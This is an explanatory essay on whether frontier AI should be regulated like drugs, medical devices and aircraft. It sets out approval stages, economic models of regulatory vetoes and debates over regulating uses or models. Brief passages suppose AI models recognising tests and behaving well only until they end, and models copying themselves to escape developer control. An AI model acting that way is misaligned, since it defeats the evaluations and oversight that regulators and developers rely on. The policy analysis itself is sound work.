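# Regulating AI as a product or as research: what drugs, aircraft, medical devices and controlled science can teach

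## Product rules, research rules and how an AI model is made

Under approval regulation, a firm must test a product and may not proceed until a regulator has seen the results and agreed. Most rich countries control new drugs this way and apply versions of the same regime to medical devices and aircraft. Over the past decade, lawyers, scientists and the heads of some AI companies have proposed approval regulation for artificial intelligence too, mainly for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Americans tend to call the proposal an "FDA for AI", after the Food and Drug Administration, the federal agency that decides which drugs and medical devices may go on sale.

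One objection to regulating AI as a product is that a drug harms the people who take it, but an AI model might do damage inside the company building it, before there is a product to sell. If so, AI may need research oversight, which means rules on which experiments people may do, who may do them and under what safeguards, whether or not a product follows. The strength of this objection depends partly on what product regulators do, and they start work long before a product is sold. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation as mandatory testing that informs a regulator's decision on whether a firm may carry out "subsequent activities". They give putting a product on the market only as an example of such an activity, so the regulator could also block earlier steps.

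### How a drug reaches the pharmacy

A drug starts as a molecule in a laboratory. A company doesn't need the FDA's permission to choose which molecules to pursue or to make them, though other laws apply, such as those on narcotics and the treatment of laboratory animals. Chemists test for useful effects and signs of toxicity, first in cells and then in animals. The FDA has some indirect influence over this testing. Its *Step 2* explains that laboratories must follow "good laboratory practice" rules on staff, equipment, written protocols and the conduct of studies. The agency may later refuse to accept data from a company that ignores those rules.

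According to the FDA's *Investigational New Drug (IND) Application*, the agency's role begins when the sponsor (usually the manufacturer) wants to test the molecule on people. The sponsor must then file an investigational new drug application, or IND. It contains the animal results, what is in the drug and how the sponsor makes it, detailed plans for the trials, and the qualifications of the doctors who will run them. The sponsor also commits to getting informed consent from the volunteers and submitting the study to an institutional review board, a committee that judges whether research on people is ethical. This control over experiments on patients is legally based on a trade rule. Federal law forbids anyone to ship a drug across state lines unless it has an approved marketing application, and the IND is technically an exemption from that ban.

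The IND takes effect 30 days after the FDA receives it unless the agency objects, or sooner if the agency agrees. The FDA's *IND Application Procedures* forbids investigators to give the drug to anyone before then. Reviewers who object can impose a "clinical hold", for instance because the trial would expose volunteers to unreasonable risk or because the application contains too little about the dangers. Holds are rare, according to the FDA's *Step 3*; more often the reviewers send comments and the trial goes ahead. The 30-day period still applies in the pilot programme that the FDA (2026) opened in September to speed up first trials in people, in which reviewers look at parts of an application as they arrive instead of waiting for the whole. The pilot is a response to international competition. Mondaq's *FDA Proposes Expedited Investigational New Drug Pilot Program To Drive Early Phase*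 (2026) reports that China overtook the United States in its share of the world's phase 1 trials in 2021.

Trials on people come in three phases, each larger than the last. In phase 1, researchers give the drug to between 20 and 100 volunteers for several months to learn what dose the body tolerates. About 70% of drugs go on to phase 2, in which up to several hundred patients take the drug for several months to two years. That is enough patients to reveal common side effects but too few to show whether the drug works. About a third of the drugs in phase 2 go on to phase 3, which enrols 300 to 3,000 patients for one to four years, and 25% to 30% of those drugs pass. By these rough FDA figures, six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter phase 1 get through all three phases.

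If a drug gets through clinical trials, its sponsor files a marketing application, a large dossier of trial results and manufacturing data, and the FDA decides whether the drug may go on sale. The agency has long expected adequate data from two large controlled trials. In June 2026, however, it issued a heavily revised draft of its guidance on how much evidence of effectiveness a sponsor needs, according to Mondaq.

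Post-market surveillance is the collection of reports and data on harm after a product is approved and on sale. It is needed partly because trials are too small to reliably reveal rare side effects. A side effect that strikes one patient in 10,000 has a 74% chance of never appearing among 3,000 trial patients, even if all of them take the drug. So the FDA gathers reports of bad reactions, and it can demand further trials, change the label or take the drug off the market. Companies do not always do the further research they promise. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the agency approved in 2008, which found that five years later their makers had fulfilled only 26 of 85 research commitments.

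American law required review of new drugs before sale long before it required review before human trials. In 1937 an American company dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze, and sold it without a toxicity test. More than a hundred people died, most of them children. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring review before sale. But doctors could still try any new chemical on any number of patients so long as they called the work an experiment, as the lawyer Andrew Tutt recounts in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017). The company that hoped to sell thalidomide in the United States relied on this exception. Thalidomide was a sedative that turned out to cause severe birth defects. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, refused to approve it, but the company had already sent it to 1,200 American physicians without the agency's knowledge, according to the FDA's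 *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* (2012), which ties 17 American births with deformities to the drug. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* puts the number of American patients who took it at about 20,000.

The controls on sale worked, but the injuries occurred at the research stage, where the 1938 law had left a gap. Congress closed that gap in 1962 with amendments that also required companies to prove that a drug works as well as that it is safe, and to report serious side effects after sale. The amendments also ended a rule that let a company start selling a drug if the FDA failed to object within 60 days.

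### Devices and aircraft

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Most class I devices, such as tongue depressors, go on sale without any review. Makers of class II devices, such as infusion pumps, usually seek "clearance" by showing that the new device is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on the market. This often requires no new trial on patients, and critics blame the shortcut for some later recalls. Class III devices, such as pacemakers and artificial heart valves, generally need full premarket approval, which rests on clinical evidence and is the closest of these routes to how drugs are regulated. The research stage has its own rules here too. Before a company tries a device on patients in a study that poses significant risk, it needs an investigational device exemption from the FDA and approval from a review board. A less risky study needs only the board's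 approval.

In the United States, an aircraft manufacturer seeks a type certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which is the agency's finding that a design meets its safety standards. The manufacturer and the FAA first settle which standards apply and how the company will show that the design meets each of them. Meanwhile, engineers can design and build parts and test them to failure on the ground, but a prototype needs an experimental certificate before it can fly. That certificate restricts where the prototype may go and whom it may carry. Company pilots test it first, and FAA pilots then take part in the flights that count towards certification. The agency lets the manufacturer's own engineers make many of the individual findings, an arrangement called delegated certification. A type certificate covers only the design. The company also needs approval of its production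 line, and every aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate. If a fault shows up in service, the FAA can order owners to repair it.

### How developers make a frontier model

Researchers begin by training models far smaller than the one they plan to build, to compare designs and mixtures of data. A model's average error in predicting text, L, falls smoothly as the amount of computation, C, increases, roughly as L = E + aC^(−b), where E is the error that would remain however much computation was used. Researchers estimate E, a and b from the small runs. The formula then predicts the large model's average error fairly well, but it is much less useful for predicting which skills the model will have. The 2024 proposal *Certified Safe*, an aviation-style licensing scheme for AI, counts sudden and unpredictable jumps in ability among the technology's main hazards, although some researchers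 attribute part of the jumps to the way tests score the answers.

Pretraining is the large first stage in which a model learns from data. The developer feeds it an enormous quantity of text and often images. The model predicts each next fragment, and a program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, so that the next prediction is slightly better. This takes thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. *Certified Safe* reports that the most expensive training run of 2017 cost about $600,000, and that by 2024 the most capable models cost more than $100 million each. Pretraining produces a file of weights, and anyone who has it can run or alter the model.

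After pretraining, a model can continue text fluently but is a poor assistant. Post-training, the later stages that shape its behaviour and skills, makes it a useful one. The developer trains it on examples of good answers, rewards it for replies that people or other models prefer, and gives it mathematics and programming problems that a computer can mark. Much of a modern model's ability to work alone on long tasks comes from post-training, and so does its tendency to refuse some requests. During post-training, the model may already be writing and running programs in a closed environment built by the developer.

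Evaluations are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can break into a computer or help someone make a weapon. Developers run some of these tests on partly trained copies, but most of them late in development. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told senators in 2023 that the company had spent more than six months evaluating GPT-4 before releasing it that year. Often before the tests are complete, the developer's own staff start using the model to write code, run experiments and prepare data for its successor. This internal deployment may last for months, whether or not the developer ever releases the model to the public. Its most extreme form is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems.

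Release makes the model available to people outside the developer. The developer can watch for misuse and withdraw the model if customers reach it through its own computers, but not if it has published the weights. Developers also repeat the later stages and release a new version every few months.

| | Drug | High-risk medical device | Aircraft | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early work | Laboratory discovery, animal tests | Bench and animal tests | Design, ground tests | Small experiments |
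| The full version comes into being | Finished compound | Prototype | Prototype | Pretraining, then post-training |
| First permission from a product regulator | IND, before the first human dose | Investigational device exemption, before the first patient | Experimental certificate, before the first flight | None under US statute |
| Main tests | Trial phases 1 to 3 | Clinical study | Company flights, then flights with the FAA | Evaluation, mostly by the developer |
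| Use by the maker in its own work | Practically none | Practically none | Test and training flights | Internal deployment |
| Decision on sale or release | FDA approves the marketing application | FDA grants premarket approval | FAA issues the type certificate | The developer decides |
| Afterwards | Side-effect reports, further trials, withdrawal | Fault reports, recalls | Fault reports, repair orders | Monitoring and updates, unless the weights are public |

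No US statute requires a developer to get a licence at any stage in the last column, though a June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary scheme of government access before release.

### Where permission first becomes necessary

The row of first permissions shows that product regulation begins before anything is sold. Each of these regimes controls part of development, starting at about the point where the work first exposes other people to danger. A chemist may make a lethal compound without asking the FDA, but must ask before giving it to a volunteer. An aircraft company may run an engine to destruction on a test stand, but needs the FAA's permission before flying a prototype over other people.

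So if AI can do harm before release, the product template may still work, but a check at release alone would be a poor copy of it, rather like American drug law between 1938 and 1962. It is harder to say what corresponds to the first dose of a drug. It could be release, or it could be internal deployment, since a model that can write programs and reach the internet from a company's network can affect people who never agreed to any trial. There is also a case for going back further. Carpenter and Ezell observe that there is little risk of anyone seizing an abandoned drug and putting it to other uses, whereas little besides security and intellectual property law prevents the misuse of a stolen or copied model. They ask whether developers should therefore need approval for a large training run, for some later modifications of a model, or for operating the datacentre that holds it.

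A drug's sponsor plans the first dose and knows in advance when it will happen. But people could first be exposed to an AI model through a theft, or through something the model does during training, at a time nobody chose. A regulator that wanted to intervene before then would have to pick an earlier stage of development and accept that it would delay many harmless projects.

Research oversight, by contrast, depends on the kind of experiment, whether or not anyone plans a product. A university biologist who wants to make a flu virus spread more easily may have to satisfy a safety committee and a funder, even with nothing to sell. Both kinds of rule can apply to the same work. A review board must approve a drug trial, for example, and under related federal rules such boards also approve psychology studies that will never lead to a product. In AI, a duty to test a model before customers get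 it is a product rule. A ban on letting a model redesign its own training without human review would be research oversight, because it would bind even a developer who meant to keep the result in-house permanently. A licence for very large training runs falls somewhere between the two, and people who argue about it often disagree over which kind of rule they are discussing.

That difference in what triggers the rules also affects enforcement. A drug company wants approval to sell its drug and will seek approval for others later, so it has good reason to keep the FDA's trust. A researcher who isn't developing a product wants nothing comparable from an overseer, so the overseer needs other leverage, such as control over funding or access to materials.

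### From "FDA for Algorithms" to "FDA for AI"

The analogy began in February 2016, when a self-driving Google car struck a bus in California. Three weeks later, Tutt (2016), in *An FDA For Algorithms*, a blog post for a conference at Yale, used the accident to argue for a new federal agency. Tutt argued that future algorithms would resemble drugs because nobody would fully understand how they produced their benefits and harms. The full 2017 article proposed barring the sale or distribution of certain algorithms until the agency found them safe and effective for their intended use, with satisfactory measures against misuse. Tutt sketched a scale from type 0, a set of fixed instructions, to type 4, an algorithm capable of recursive self-improvement, and would have reserved scrutiny for the most opaque and dangerous types, exempting most software.

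One of the sample standards would require a self-driving car to demonstrate, with 95% confidence, fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. If fatal accidents occur at random, a fleet would need to drive about 265 million miles without one to meet that standard. Much of that driving would have to be on public roads, among people who had not volunteered, so the test would need the kind of supervision an IND provides.

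Tutt did want the agency to supervise development as well as use, and argued that careful design could prevent many harms. But an algorithm would need the agency's approval only before it went on the market. That timing worked for cars and hiring software but much less well for type 4, because an algorithm that improves itself can do so before it is sold. The 2016 post had put that development aside as "probably a long way off".

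The idea had a modest following for some years. The AI Now Institute, a New York research group that has traced the phrase, lists an article by Olaf Groth, Mark Nitzberg and the computer scientist Stuart Russell that called for drug-style trials of algorithms. After ChatGPT's release, a US Senate subcommittee heard three witnesses on the regulation of AI on 16 May 2023. In the transcript, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*, Senator John Kennedy asks each of them what they would do if they were king or queen for a day. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, asked first for "a safety review like we use with the FDA prior to widespread deployment", and second for an agency that would monitor products afterwards and could recall them. Altman wanted an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", with tests that a model must pass before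 deployment and audits by outside experts. Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred rules for particular uses of AI and did not think the country needed a new agency.

Marcus and Altman proposed checks at different stages, though they sounded much alike and the senators mostly treated them as if they agreed. Marcus wanted a check before wide deployment. In his opening statement, Altman spoke of licences for developing powerful models as well as releasing them, which goes further than Tutt's approval before sale. His example of a useful test was whether a model can copy itself and escape from its developer's control. It would be strange to leave that test until just before deployment, because a model that could escape might already have done so.

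Both proposals and objections multiplied after the hearing. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, two critics of technology regulation, argued that licensing would lead to stagnation. The AI Now Institute saw promise in putting the burden of proof on companies, but worried that certification could become a box-ticking exercise and that the industry might capture its regulator. In late 2023, Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, drew a broader lesson from the FDA, noting that its processes start before a product is designed and continue long after it is sold.

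*Certified Safe* took that lesson furthest, drawing mainly on how aircraft are regulated. Under its scheme, a developer planning a training run above a large threshold of computation would first need a training authorisation, which would cover the timetable, the expected growth in the model's abilities and the security of the weights. During training, the regulator would write a list of requirements and the developer would plan an experiment to meet each one. The developer would get permission to deploy the model only after it had run the experiments and the regulator had checked the results. The first obstacle the paper lists is deployment without permission, for example by a company that uses the model internally.

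## The theory of approval before sale, and the conditions it needs

A regulator deciding whether to approve a new product can ask for more information before accepting the risk. Since the early 2000s, political scientists and economists have used mathematical models to study what such a regulator should do and how firms respond when it can refuse approval. These models show what a veto adds to a request for tests. They also show how much the regulator has to know, and a good deal of that knowledge is missing for AI.

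### One decision, worked through

Suppose that one product in ten is harmful, that a good product benefits society by 1 unit, and that a harmful one sets it back by 20. Approving an untested product then has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1. A regulator with no further information should refuse every product, even though nine in ten are good.

If the regulator adds a test that 95% of good products and 30% of harmful ones pass, then 855 good products and 30 harmful ones out of 1,000 get through. A product that passes therefore has a 30/885, or 3.4%, chance of being harmful, and approving it has an expected value of about +0.29. The regulator still approves 30 harmful products (false approvals) and rejects 45 good ones (false rejections).

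The regulator might do better to wait. If it requires a second, independent test of the 885 products and refuses those that fail, it keeps out 21 of the 30 harmful products, along with about 43 good ones. The expected value for each of the 885 rises from 0.29 to 0.71. A third test adds a little more. A fourth adds nothing, because a product that had passed three tests would still be worth approving, though only just, if it failed the fourth.

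The more harm a bad product can do, the more evidence a regulator needs before approving it. If a harmful product causes a loss of 1,000 instead of 20, approval makes sense only when the odds of harm are below 1 to 1,000. The odds start at 1 to 9, and each pass multiplies them by 0.30/0.95, or about 0.32. After four passes they are about 1 to 905, which is still slightly too high, and after a fifth they are about 1 to 2,900. Requiring five passes means that 23% of good products will fail at least once.

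This calculation assumes that the tests are independent. If harmful products that pass once would pass every time, repeating the test weeds out none of them, and the chance of harm never drops below 3.4%. If a harmful product causes a loss of 1,000, approving a product that has passed would then lose at least 33 on average, however many times it had passed. The result is worse if harmful products pass as often as good ones. One in ten of the products that pass is then harmful, the same share as before testing, so the regulator has learned nothing. Harmful AI models would pass as often as good ones if they could recognise a test and behave well until it was over.

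### When to approve and when to wait

In the example the regulator counts passes. Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, models one that watches trial results accumulate and must decide at each moment whether to approve or wait. The unknown is μ, the rate at which the product would harm people. Before the trials, the regulator expects a danger of m, with variance s. If trials of length t have produced an amount of harm x, and chance adds noise with variance σ², the new estimate is

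μ̂ = (m/s + x/σ²) / (1/s + t/σ²).

This is a weighted average of the initial guess and the trial results, and the results get more weight as t grows. The remaining uncertainty, S = 1/(1/s + t/σ²), also shrinks.

The regulator approves a product when its estimated danger falls to a threshold. If there were nothing more to learn, that threshold would be δA, where A is the regulator's benefit from approving and δ is the rate at which it discounts the future. At that level, the benefit equals the discounted harm. While much uncertainty remains, the threshold is below δA, because more trials might show that the product is worse than it looks. The regulator should therefore hold back some products whose apparent benefits already exceed their apparent risks. As the uncertainty shrinks, waiting becomes less valuable and the threshold rises towards δA. Pressure from patients increases A and so brings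 approval forward. Some products never reach the threshold, which amounts to rejection even if the regulator never formally rejects them.

Carpenter treats approval as irreversible because the FDA can take a drug off the market but can't recover the reputation it lost by approving the drug. With AI, approval may be literally irreversible once a developer has published the model's weights.

In the model, among products that eventually win approval, those from firms with many past submissions get through faster because the regulator starts out less uncertain about their work. Up to a point, this holds even for a familiar firm with a poor safety record. Even a neutral regulator would therefore approve big firms' products quickly, which an outsider might mistake for a sign that the industry had captured it. If an AI agency worked this way, the few developers with long records would have an advantage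 over newcomers even if every official were honest.

### Why a veto makes firms test more

In Carpenter's model, the regulator receives trial results without anyone having to decide to produce them. In reality, the firm pays for the trials and can stop them, and *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) includes this in its model. The firm pays a steady cost for research, and everyone sees the results. Because the firm gains the same amount from approval whether the product is good or bad, it does research only to persuade the regulator.

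A firm like this would not test at all if it didn't need permission to sell. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) finds that without regulation it would sell the product immediately and never withdraw it. Real firms have reputations to protect and may face lawsuits, so they do some testing. But as long as the regulator's standard is higher than the firm's own, the firm must run more tests to avoid a veto.

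Required tests can cost so much that a firm abandons a product that is probably good. Suppose the firm in the example would earn 10 from approval, each test costs it 1, and it knows no more about the product than the regulator does. If it needs one pass, it will pay for the test, since it has an 88.5% chance of earning the 10. If it needs five, it has a 70% chance of success and expects to pay for 4.2 tests, because it stops at the first failure. Testing is still worthwhile, since the firm expects to spend 4.2 and earn 7.0. But if each of the five tests costs 2, the firm expects to spend 8.4 to earn 7.0, so it abandons a product that had a 90% chance of being good.

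Henry and Ottaviani find the same tension in three versions of their model, which they match to periods of American drug law. In the early twentieth century, a firm could in effect present its evidence once, and doctors and patients could accept or reject the drug. In the version that matches this period, the firm stops testing as soon as its evidence is just strong enough for them to accept. With the numbers above, that happens when the chance that the product is good reaches 20/21, or about 95%. The second version resembles the law after 1938, when the FDA could ask for more data if it was not satisfied. The regulator gets stronger evidence for the products it approves, but firms give up sooner on products whose early results are poor. In the third version, which resembles the law after 1962, the regulator commits to a standard before research starts, which benefits both it and the firm.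 The regulator's best standard is more lenient than the one it would insist on in the second version, because firms then keep testing for longer.

Whether a veto is worth having depends on the cost of testing. If research were free and delay harmless, a regulator that committed in advance would learn everything and make no mistakes. When research is expensive enough, Henry and Ottaviani find that society does better under the first version, in which the firm decides when to stop. AI looks like a favourable case in this respect, since a developer can run many evaluations in the time it takes to recruit patients for one drug trial. But inexpensive tests don't help if they can't distinguish safe models from dangerous ones.

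The model also assumes that the regulator sees every result. The outcome would be the same if the firm saw the results first and could prove any it chose to reveal, as long as the regulator knew how long the research had lasted. But suppose a firm can run the test ten times in private and report a single pass. A harmful product has a 97% chance of passing at least once in ten independent attempts. The reported pass is almost worthless, because the chance of harm is still 9.7% and approval would lose about 1.05 on average. An AI developer can rerun an evaluation with different instructions or settings without any hospital or review board noticing. A regulator would therefore need a record of every run, including those with unfavorable results.

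### What the firm knows and the regulator doesn't

A firm usually knows more about its product than it can prove. Carpenter and Ting (2007), in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, model a firm that has private information about whether its product is promising or doubtful. The firm can run up to two public experiments and then apply for approval or withdraw. A promising product meets the regulator's standard after one success, but a doubtful one needs two.

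When a product has had just one success, the regulator can't tell whether it is promising or doubtful. Approving every such product would lead firms with doubtful ones to apply too, while refusing them all would mean that promising products never got through on one success. The regulator's best policy is often to approve a random share of them, set so that applying is barely worthwhile for a firm with a doubtful product. This deters the worst applications but can't screen out products that fall just below the standard, so the regulator makes both false approvals and false rejections. It would make neither error, as Carpenter and Ting define them, if it knew what the firm knew and could run the experiments itself.

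The model also predicts that the effect of firm size on false approvals depends on how long a firm tests before applying. After little testing, false approvals are more likely for firms that can test cheaply, which tend to be large. A large company with a doubtful product would often rather run another test than apply early, so the regulator has reason to trust its early applications and approves more of them. After long testing, false approvals are more likely for small firms, because a small firm that has paid for expensive tests appears to believe in its product and the regulator trusts it too readily. Carpenter and Ting found support for the prediction about false approvals in data on FDA decisions.

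Developers of frontier models have private information of this kind. Their staff know which training runs went wrong, how the model behaved when they used it in their own work, and which evaluations they ran but left out of the report. The theory suggests that a regulator who saw only the final application would make mistakes even if it judged that application perfectly.

### The models place the harm after approval

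All of these models count the harm from a bad product only after the regulator approves it. In Henry and Ottaviani's model, research costs the firm money but hurts nobody. In Carpenter's, the regulator observes harm to trial subjects, but only harm after approval counts against it. This simplification is tolerable for drugs because the IND and the review boards deal with danger to volunteers separately, and far fewer people take part in trials than will take the drug.

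Waiting until the point of sale to regulate is less tolerable if a product can do its worst damage during development. Suppose that 90% of products are good and worth 1 each, that the other 10% are harmful and cause a loss of 1,000 each, and that one harmful product in ten does its damage before the regulator decides. The expected loss from that early damage is 0.1 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 10 per product, whatever the regulator decides. A perfect decision at the point of sale could gain at most 0.9 per product. These figures are invented, and the real chance of serious harm before release may be far smaller. Even so, a better test at release can't undo harm that has already happened. To prevent it, the regulator would have to use its veto earlier and with less evidence, since it couldn't test a model that did not yet exist.

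The opposite problem arises when harm shows only after a product is in use. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, analyse such activities when they are costly to undo, and ask when a regulator should promise not to reopen its decision. Henry and colleagues compare approval with two remedies that work after sale: orders to withdraw a product, and liability, which makes the firm pay for harm. The best mix depends on how much of a good product's benefit goes to people other than the firm. When very little does, liability usefully discourages firms from pursuing doubtful products. When a great deal does, as with a vaccine in a pandemic, they recommend lenient approval and no liability, so that firms keep developing.

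AI may well bring large benefits that its developers don't capture, which on this reasoning favours leniency. But the theoretical model includes only one harmful outcome, whose severity the regulator knows. Liability also works only if the firm survives to pay, and the damage from an AI catastrophe could exceed everything its developer owns.

### Conditions that medicine meets and AI may not

This mathematics assumes a product to judge, a known firm seeking its approval, and a test with known error rates. Twenty years later, Carpenter, who has spent much of his career studying the FDA, returned to these assumptions with Carson Ezell. The two list the conditions that let approval regulation work in medicine and ask whether frontier AI meets them. As of late 2026, some of their 2024 answers have held up better than others.

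Approval before sale requires a regulator to be able to identify what it has approved. A drug molecule is the same in every pill and every trial, so evidence from thousands of patients can be combined. A file of weights is just as fixed until somebody alters it, but further training can change how a model behaves, and so can software that gives it tools or lets it act on its own. Carpenter and Ezell see difficulty in deciding when an altered model counts as a new one, and in knowing whether evidence about one version applies to another. In 2026 this condition is only partly met. A regulator could identify the exact file it had tested, but developers soon replace it, and customers connect models to systems that the tests did not include.

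Lawmakers have tried to define which models matter by the computation used to train them, a crude measure. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) points out that the threshold in a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, was 10^26 operations. That was just above the computation used to train the largest model then in use, so the order's reporting duties covered no existing system.

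The firms are easier to identify, because training a frontier model is so expensive that only a few companies can do it, all of them well known in the field. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval regulation works best in an industry with a few large firms, partly because such firms can afford compliance departments that keep records and deal with the regulator. The companies that build the biggest models largely fit this description, but the people who alter published weights do not, since altering weights costs far less than training a model. Companies that build products on other people's models are also numerous, and they often lack the expertise or access to test them properly.

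Risk is much harder to measure for AI than for drugs. Drug regulators have a fairly complete list of what can go wrong. They know that many drugs strain the liver, for example, and have established ways to detect the damage and estimate how often it will occur. Carpenter and Ezell contrast this with two kinds of ignorance about AI. Under Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, people can list the possible events but can't put probabilities on them. Under what they call deep ambiguity, people can't even complete the list. They compare "red-teaming", in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, with the stress tests that regulators run on banks. Stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis missed the danger because none included a large enough fall in house prices.

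In the worked example, with harm at 20, approval after one pass is worthwhile only if fewer than about 43% of harmful products pass the test. A regulator who believed the figure was 30% when it was 50% would approve products at an average loss. To estimate the figure, testers need products they know to be harmful. Toxicologists have many known liver poisons to test with, but nobody has a collection of AI models that have caused catastrophes. This condition remains mostly unmet in 2026. Testers can measure particular abilities, such as skill at breaking into computers, much better than they can estimate the chance that a model with those abilities will do serious damage.

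Even a good test is of little use if the regulator can't tell whether the firm ran it. Drug trials take place in hospitals, follow plans that the sponsor has filed with the FDA, and involve outside doctors and statisticians. An AI company can run an evaluation entirely in-house. Carpenter and Ezell compare AI developers with American banks, which report hundreds of figures to regulators every quarter. In 2022 US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners. Nothing on that scale exists for AI, and American developers still have considerable freedom to choose what outsiders see.

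The regulator must also know that development is taking place. Hardly anyone can build a nuclear reactor in secret, and a drug company can't sell much of an unapproved drug, because insurers won't pay for it. Large training runs are also hard to hide, because they need huge numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity, and the datacentre's owner can see both. A regulator could detect most frontier-scale pretraining if the law required datacentre owners to report it. Post-training and internal deployment are harder to distinguish from a company's ordinary work on the same chips. An internal model also has no outside buyer, doctor or insurer who might refuse it.

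The last condition is that the regulator can enforce its decisions. A firm can move its work to a country with weaker rules, and a foreign developer may publish weights that anyone can download. Carpenter and Ezell expect these gaps in enforcement to matter more for AI than for medicine, because one country's unsafe model could cause harm everywhere. But countries do not always compete to have the weakest rules. European drug regulation was once laxer than American regulation but moved towards the American standard, and many observers now consider it stricter.

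Carpenter and Ezell judge two of these gaps the most serious. The first is that rigorous tests and limits on development and deployment are difficult to enforce. The second, which they think is perhaps more important, is that approval regulation relies on large samples and well-defined risks, while AI evaluation has no established indicators of catastrophic risk. The enforcement gap looks easier to close. Governments know how to inspect companies and require reports from datacentres, but they cannot obtain a reliable test of catastrophic risk simply by requiring one.

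Carpenter and Ezell also say their analysis is not "an impossibility result". Medicine did not meet the conditions at first either. The federal drug law of 1906 gave the government no veto over new drugs, and the present system took most of a century to develop, alongside advances in pharmacology and statistics. AI regulators might learn to run strict rules by starting with lighter ones, such as duties to register models and report incidents. *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter, 2024), an early draft of the argument, adds that rules on AI may be easier to reverse than rules elsewhere, and so less risky to try. The weakness of this gradual approach, as Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge, is that the worst harms may be hard to recover from. American drug law improved after disasters that killed or injured limited numbers of people, but an AI disaster might leave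 nobody able to apply the lesson.

### Does approval create the knowledge it needs?

One good argument for approval regulation is that it could push companies to find ways to measure the risks of AI, which critics say nobody can do. The AI Now Institute takes this argument from the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who holds that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. Companies did the research because they couldn't sell their drugs without it, and the whole field learned from the results. A 2007 law spread this knowledge further by requiring the FDA to publish the analysis behind its approvals of new drugs and requiring companies to publish some of their data.

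On this view, the opacity of AI is a reason to regulate it, because the companies that know most about their models have little incentive to investigate awkward questions or share the answers. The AI Now Institute wants developers to produce evidence of benefits as well as risks, so that regulators can weigh one against the other. It also argues that regulators have the most power before a product is sold. Large technology companies can treat fines as a business expense, but not a refusal to approve their product. Stein and Dunlop, in *Safe before Sale*, their 2023 report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, credit the FDA's culture as well as its legal powers with helping to find and reduce risks at every stage.

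The history supports this argument only in part. Approval did create a demand for evidence, but much of the science that met it came from elsewhere. Carpenter and Ezell note that the FDA's thinking about phased trials drew heavily on cancer researchers, especially at the government's National Cancer Institute. Some of the early tests were also simple. The company that dissolved its drug in antifreeze in 1937 could have discovered the danger by testing the mixture on animals. An AI regulator, by contrast, would be asking for some tests that nobody yet knows how to design.

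Henry and Ottaviani's model also suggests that a firm that tests only to win approval will produce whatever evidence the regulator accepts. If the regulator can tell a good test from a bad one, its veto will lead firms to produce real knowledge, possibly a lot of it; otherwise, developers will spend their money on getting good scores. An AI agency would therefore need researchers, either its own or independent, who try to show that the accepted tests can fail.

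The AI Now Institute does not endorse a new agency, and it doubts that the FDA's method suits general-purpose models. A drug's sponsor says which disease the drug treats, and the regulator checks that claim. The maker of a general-purpose model makes few claims that specific, and nobody can list all the ways people will use it. The institute therefore thinks approval best fits particular applications, such as a system that screens job applicants. For the underlying models, it would at least require documentation, including of the training data, and it suggests that the methods financial regulators use for system-wide risks may be a better guide than the FDA's. This division makes sense for harms that depend on how people use a model, but it does much less about a model that is dangerous in its developer's hands, before anyone has built an application on it.

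## Arguments over whether to regulate uses, models or development

The AI Now Institute and many people in the AI industry prefer regulating applications to regulating the underlying models, even though the institute distrusts the industry. Others want a regulator to check every powerful model before release, and a third group thinks the rules must begin during development. These groups disagree mostly about whether the danger comes from what people do with a model, the model itself, or the work of making it.

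### The motor and the blender

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist with stakes in several AI start-ups, made the best-known case for regulating uses. The *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, which he gave to a US Senate forum in 2023, compares AI to the electric motor. A motor is a technology that becomes part of an application when someone builds it into a blender or a car. A regulator can work out what might go wrong with a blender, but can't tell whether the blender is safe by examining its motor.

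In *Blenders Versus Bombs* (2024), Ng compared AI models to motors to argue against SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required developers of very large models to take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass casualties. Ng argued that if the law held motor makers liable for guided bombs, they would close down or make motors too weak to be useful, which would prevent people from making blenders and dialysis machines as well as bombs. The governor vetoed the bill that September.

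The argument for regulating uses has three premises. First, the same model can be used for good or bad ends, and nothing in the model separates the two. Second, the people who build and use applications can control the risks better than the model's developer can. Third, a model harms nobody until somebody applies it. In a statement, Ng describes a system being tested in a company's datacentre as "essentially a piece of math".

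*AI safety is not a model property* (2024), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best case that a model lacks the information to distinguish good uses from bad. A phishing email tricks its reader into opening a harmful link, but its text may only mention an urgent deadline. The harm is in the linked page, which is not part of the model's input, so a model that refused to write phishing emails would have to refuse ordinary emails too. Most of a would-be bioterrorist's questions would likewise be about general biology. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, in email filters for example. They also think a company can catch misuse more easily in retrospect, because an analyst then has much more evidence, such as hundreds of requests from one account.

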